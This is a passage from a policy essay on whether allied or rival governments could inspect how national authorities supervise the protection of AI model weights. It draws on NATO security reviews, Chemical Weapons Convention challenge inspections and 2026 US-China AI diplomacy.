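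These odds are much better than NATO's inspectors can expect in a country with 120 sites. An allied team could recheck all four laboratories in a second week, so unlike NATO, it wouldn't need a national authority to reduce the number of visits it makes. It would still need one for its legal powers and to limit how many secrets foreigners see.

### Guarding one's own secrets

NATO allies have grounds to inspect one another's security because each holds the others' secrets. An AI laboratory mostly guards model weights that it made itself, so if another government asks how well it protects them, the laboratory can reply that it stands to lose more than anyone if that protection fails.

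A laboratory that spent a billion dollars on a model has a better reason to protect it than a registry clerk has to protect an ally's assessment, but the company wouldn't bear all the harm from a theft. If a hostile state used a stolen American model to attack hospitals in Denmark, Danes would suffer, while the company would lose only some of its market. Security also slows researchers down, so a company racing its competitors may well spend less on it than its own government, let alone Denmark's, would like.

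Denmark therefore has an interest in American supervision, but it can't put pressure on a Californian laboratory by withholding secrets, as NATO allies do with one another. It could refuse to buy the laboratory's products, the pressure Trager and colleagues want to organise, but alone it would be a small customer. The Netherlands has more influence, because the world's leading chip-makers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

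The comparison with NATO is closest when a laboratory runs its model in another country. If a Californian company keeps a copy of its weights in a Norwegian data centre, Norway is guarding somebody else's secret, and the company and the American government can both reasonably ask how Norway supervises the site. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they can decline to send the next model, which is much like originator control. This might be the first situation in which governments accept a review, since the host wants the data centre and the owner wants its weights to be safe. Once Norway had let American inspectors review its supervision, it could ask to review American supervision in return.

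Allies could also create shared secrets deliberately. If several governments jointly paid to train a model for their armed forces, or gave a laboratory classified data to train one on, each would have a direct stake in the security of every site that held the model's weights. If the data was NATO classified information, NATO's existing rules would apply to part of the work.

### A hundredfold growth between visits

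NATO's 24-month limit for national inspections suits registries because they change slowly. A safe that was good enough in 2024 is probably still good enough in 2026. AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks.

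At that rate, the length of the tasks models can handle doubles 6.7 times in 24 months, an increase of about 100 times. Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours at the time. If the trend continued for two years, they would handle tasks of about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person.

| Months between visits | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2 times |
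| 7.2 | 4 times |
| 12 | 10 times |
| 18 | 32 times |
| 24 | About 100 times |

The trend may slow, and a hundred times the time horizon doesn't mean a hundred times the danger. But a more capable model is worth more to a thief, so a laboratory that needed level 3 on one visit may need level 5 by the next. It may also have moved to a data centre the inspectors have never seen. Legislation has the same difficulty. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out, and by then models could have time horizons 32 times as long.

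This also weakens the calculation for the four laboratories. With a two-year cycle, the third visit takes place four years after the first, which is too late for the 78% chance of finding a flaw to be of much use. If the visits were six months apart, all three would fit into a year.

More frequent visits look feasible because few countries have leading laboratories. If five states were each visited every 7.2 months, the inspectors would make about eight visits a year, about half as many as the NOS would need to inspect all 32 NATO members every two years. The national authorities might have more trouble keeping up than the inspectors, since they would have to respond to one review while preparing for the next.

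Certain events could also trigger an inspection before the next scheduled one, much as NATO's computer systems need new approval under certain conditions. These events could include a new data centre, a new owner, or a model with four times the time horizon of the last one the authority had checked. The authority would have to inspect the laboratory before the company went ahead, and tell the allied inspectors once it had done so.

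Between visits, the inspectors could ask for documents. ICAO can send a state a mandatory request for information about its supervision, and an incomplete or late answer can lead to a finding. Every three months, an allied office could ask each AI authority for the date of its latest inspection at each laboratory and a list of unresolved problems. If an authority couldn't produce that list within a week, the inspectors would have good reason to bring their next visit forward.

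## Whether rival states could accept such a review

Allied inspectors and their hosts both want the host's laboratory to be secure against theft, but inspectors from a rival state may not. If American inspectors found a gap in the defences of a laboratory in Hangzhou, Washington might prefer to leave it open for its own spies. Chinese inspectors in San Francisco would have the same incentive.

Rivals sometimes gain from each other's good security. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to steal a model that could help them make a biological weapon, whichever country trained it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a precedent from the Cold War. The United States chose to share with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent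 unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But when Washington considered offering Pakistan similar help, the Pakistani government worried that the technology might let the Americans disable its weapons, and nobody found a way to resolve this concern.

### What the inspectors could learn

An inspector nearly always sees more than the inspection requires. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his regime protected itself, and that foreign powers could then use this information to attack it. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to examine civilian biotechnology companies and perhaps their trade secrets.

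Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about data centres. An inspector who walks through one sees the layout of the building, the chips and the cables, but not the weights or the code. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted visits to much more sensitive places under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the inspectors could not enter the factories.

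This optimism applies better to checking what a data centre does than to checking how well it is guarded. An inspector checking whether the chips are training a forbidden model can ignore the alarms, but one reviewing security has to examine them.

Inspectors could best avoid exposing the host's weaknesses to a rival by reporting less. They could tell the rival government only whether the guards responded within an agreed time limit, not how long they took. Even learning that the guards were too slow would help a spy, so the inspectors could give the host two weeks to fix the problem before reporting it, much as aviation security auditors do.

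### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to open chemical plants and military bases to inspectors without exposing everything inside. They settled on managed access, in which the host must admit inspectors to a site but can negotiate how much they see of each part. Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which any member can request at any location in another member's territory. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector for the convention's enforcement body, called this the treaty's most significant aspect.

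Suppose one member suspects another of making nerve agent at a pesticide plant. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspection would go like this:

1. The accusing state names the site, the suspected violation and the information behind its suspicion. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.
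2. The Director-General chooses a small team that includes no citizens of either state. The accuser may send an observer, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees.
3. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It can accept the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site or propose a wider one, and it must bring the team there within 36 hours of landing. If they can't agree on a boundary within another 72 hours, the host's version stands.
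4. At the boundary, the team photographs and logs departing vehicles, and can inspect some of them. It can also take air and soil samples from a band up to 50 metres wide outside the site.
5. The host must let the team in within 108 hours of landing. Its staff point out areas that they consider sensitive and unrelated to the accusation.
6. Inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and restrict sample tests to whether particular chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.
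7. If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden object has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a shroud, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
8. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. The team's report assesses how much access the host gave, and the host can ask for unrelated confidential information to stay out of circulation.

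Because of the seventh step, covering a machine does not amount to refusing. The host still has to answer the question about it, and if the host hides too much, the report will record that.

Governments rehearsed managed access before they adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention. A document list from the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, includes Spain's report on a trial challenge inspection in June 1992. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory", although the treaty had been in force for 23 years. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the convention's enforcement body with managing a range of lapses through responses such as informal clarification and technical help. Managed access therefore has detailed rules and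 has been rehearsed, but there is little evidence of how it works when one hostile government accuses another.

States may hesitate to accuse one another because they would have to explain their suspicions, which could expose a spy or an intercepted message. They would also be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

The method would also work less well at an AI laboratory. The host can have 120 hours between learning the location and admitting the inspectors. Traces of a chemical may survive five days of cleaning, but an engineer can delete a file in minutes. The rules also exempt people leaving the site, and their private cars, from searches. This exemption matters more at an AI laboratory because a pocket-sized drive holding several terabytes is much easier to carry out than a tank of nerve agent.

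A more basic difficulty is that managed access protects secrets that are unrelated to what inspectors need to check. The host at a pesticide plant can usually log off its computers without hiding any nerve agent, but an AI laboratory's computers contain both its secrets and most of the evidence about how well it protects them. Rival inspectors would need tests whose results they could see without seeing the system itself, such as the attempt to copy a dummy file.

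### A host that lies

Herman Simm deceived his own government as well as NATO's inspectors. A rival government might itself order its AI authority to lie, and could prepare records and witnesses to support the lie. Harack and colleagues observe that a state could show inspectors its laws, and even cases in which it enforced them, but would find it very hard to prove that it wasn't secretly acting against them.

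Inspecting a rival's supervisor is much less useful than inspecting an ally's. A complete set of inspection reports is fairly good evidence that an ally's laboratories were inspected, but a rival could have fabricated the reports. Inspectors would have to check more of the rival's laboratories themselves and rely on evidence that the host doesn't control.

As in an allied review, inspectors could use chip sales records as one source of evidence. If the records show that a country has bought a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 950,000 of them, the other 50,000 could still supply several large secret projects. A gap of 1,000 would be much less worrying. The method is weaker for China, which makes some of its own chips.

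Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining six kinds of checks, which they call layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence work by other governments

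For example, if the six layers were independent and each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. But the layers aren't completely independent, because a government that staffs a secret project only with loyal people makes both whistleblowing and revealing interviews less likely.

### Penalties when nothing is shared

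NATO members can quietly stop sharing intelligence with an ally they distrust. The United States and China share so little intelligence that neither could do the other much harm by withholding it.

Rival states would need an arrangement in which a cheater had something to lose. If each side's inspectors visited the other's laboratories, a government that blocked a visit could expect to lose its own access in return. This would work only if both governments valued what they learned from the visits. Frequent inspections would also help, because a cheating state gains until the other side notices and reacts.

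Access to American chips might be a stronger incentive. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it can't use those restrictions as a new threat, but it could offer to relax them. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on exports to whole countries. Chinese companies that wanted the chips would then have a reason to accept inspectors, and American manufacturers would have a reason to lobby for the arrangement.

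Harack and colleagues propose a third possibility, in which both states move some of their computing power to data centres in neutral countries. A state that left the agreement would risk losing whatever it had put there. The states could begin with a small amount and increase it together, so that neither had to trust the other with much at first.

### Neutral inspectors, mutual visits and machines

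Rivals could keep each other's officials out by using a neutral inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Both sides would then have to trust the inspectors and the security of their files. Neutral inspectors might also be hard to find, because many of the people who understand a leading laboratory's defences have worked for an American or Chinese company.

Rival states could inspect each other without setting up a new organisation, and each government could choose inspectors it trusts. But some inspectors might be intelligence officers, and the country with the better models would risk revealing more than it could learn. The two sides would also have to agree on every detail of a visit. The verification protocol for the 1991 American–Soviet treaty on strategic weapons ran to 500 pages, according to Harack and colleagues.

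Automated checks can reveal less of a state's secret information than human inspections. One useful tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation to check whether it has changed.

Suppose a laboratory logs 10,000 openings of its model weights each month and gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each entry on the same day. At the end of the month, the inspectors choose 300 entries at random and the laboratory reveals only those, keeping the other 9,700 secret. If somebody has since rewritten 1% of the log, the chance that at least one of the 300 won't match its commitment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

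The commitments prove that nobody rewrote the log, but not that the log was accurate in the first place. If an engineer copied the weights and the system never recorded it, every entry would still match its commitment. The inspectors would need a second source, such as a device that recorded all traffic on the network cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that joint monitoring of traffic in and out of data centres could reduce the risk that someone improperly moves a model's weights.

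| Approach | Advantage for rivals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral inspectorate | Neither side's officials enter the other's sites | Both sides must trust the inspectors and their files |
| Mutual visits | Each side can retaliate by stopping visits | The visitors may be spies |
| Technical checks | Machines can report a result without the data behind it | Much of the equipment is unproven |

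Technical checks still need people to confirm that the monitoring device is on the right cable and that there isn't a second cable. Harack and colleagues therefore want both sides to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Some questions may also need human judgement, which is awkward because people's memories can't be wiped like a computer's. For extreme cases, they consider having assessors live and work in isolation for years after seeing the secrets, though they think this would usually be unworkable.

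The most plausible arrangement for rivals is probably one in which neutral inspectors install and check the machines that do the daily monitoring, but it isn't ready yet. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers had made substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

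### What the recent proposals would inspect

The main proposals of 2025 mostly concern checking what states do with AI, while the NATO Office of Security checks how well member states supervise the protection of secrets.

Harack and colleagues come closest to NATO's approach when they discuss indirect verification, in which outsiders rely on a domestic regulator instead of checking everything themselves. Their options include the certification of states and peer review, in which states send experts to examine one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do with their controls on money laundering. They predict that inspecting states will prefer direct checks, which give them better information, and that inspected states will prefer indirect ones, which protect their secrets. They don't take a side, but they assume direct checks for the rest of their analysis.

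They also consider security when one state shares AI knowledge with another. The recipient might have to show that its controls on staff and computers prevent theft, forbidden uses, and transfer to others without the sender's consent. This is very similar to originator control in NATO, but rivals are unlikely to share much that needs such protection.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks for rules about the models, data and code in very large AI projects. The layers don't necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity, and the proposal leaves open which organisations should do the checking. But Baker and colleagues think some layers could help with security too. Whistleblowers, for example, could reveal whether most employees follow security practices that affect their daily work.

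Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, have drafted a complete treaty. It would bar anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks) until they can do so safely. Each member would have a domestic agency to deter and punish forbidden research. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside high-risk organisations, so the treaty wouldn't depend on the agencies' own reports.

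The draft also borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, and each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. But every inspection would need the consensus of an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the chemical convention, a suspected state can't block an inspection on its own. The host could also give foreign inspectors less physical access to highly sensitive sites, so military laboratories might remain largely closed, as they probably would in an allied review.

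*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert nuclear technology to military purposes. A brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board includes something closer to a review of supervision. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the brief covers ways to confirm how developers trained a system, what the system can do and whether somebody tested its safety properly.

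Researchers may have concentrated on use because rival governments fear a secret project more than a badly guarded one. That focus makes sense if the main danger is the rival itself, but it does not address the danger that a third party steals the rival's model.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, while Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

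When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both governments' official texts, and neither passage mentions inspection or verification. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text called it AI. Inspectors would need much more precise definitions.

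The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without agreeing on what it meant. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. None of these accounts mentions inspectors. Shortly before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China.

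The two governments also disagree about what counts as theft. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July talks, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026).

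A review of how laboratories protect their weights would miss distillation, because the copier needs only the answers the model gives customers and the weights never leave the secure network. Inspectors could instead look for copied answers in a Chinese company's training data, but the method Baker and colleagues describe is meant for large projects and might miss a violation in a small part of the data. The company would also have to let Americans, or machines that Americans trusted, examine some of its most valuable material to investigate an accusation it rejects.

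The incident channel is a more realistic place to start. If China reported that criminals had stolen a model's weights, the United States would want to know which model it was and whether the thieves still had access, and China might be willing to answer some of those questions. The two governments could also repeat Spain's 1992 experiment with a trial inspection at an old data centre that held nothing more sensitive than an obsolete model. They would learn how much inspectors could still find out after the host had covered what it wanted to hide, without either side putting valuable secrets at risk.
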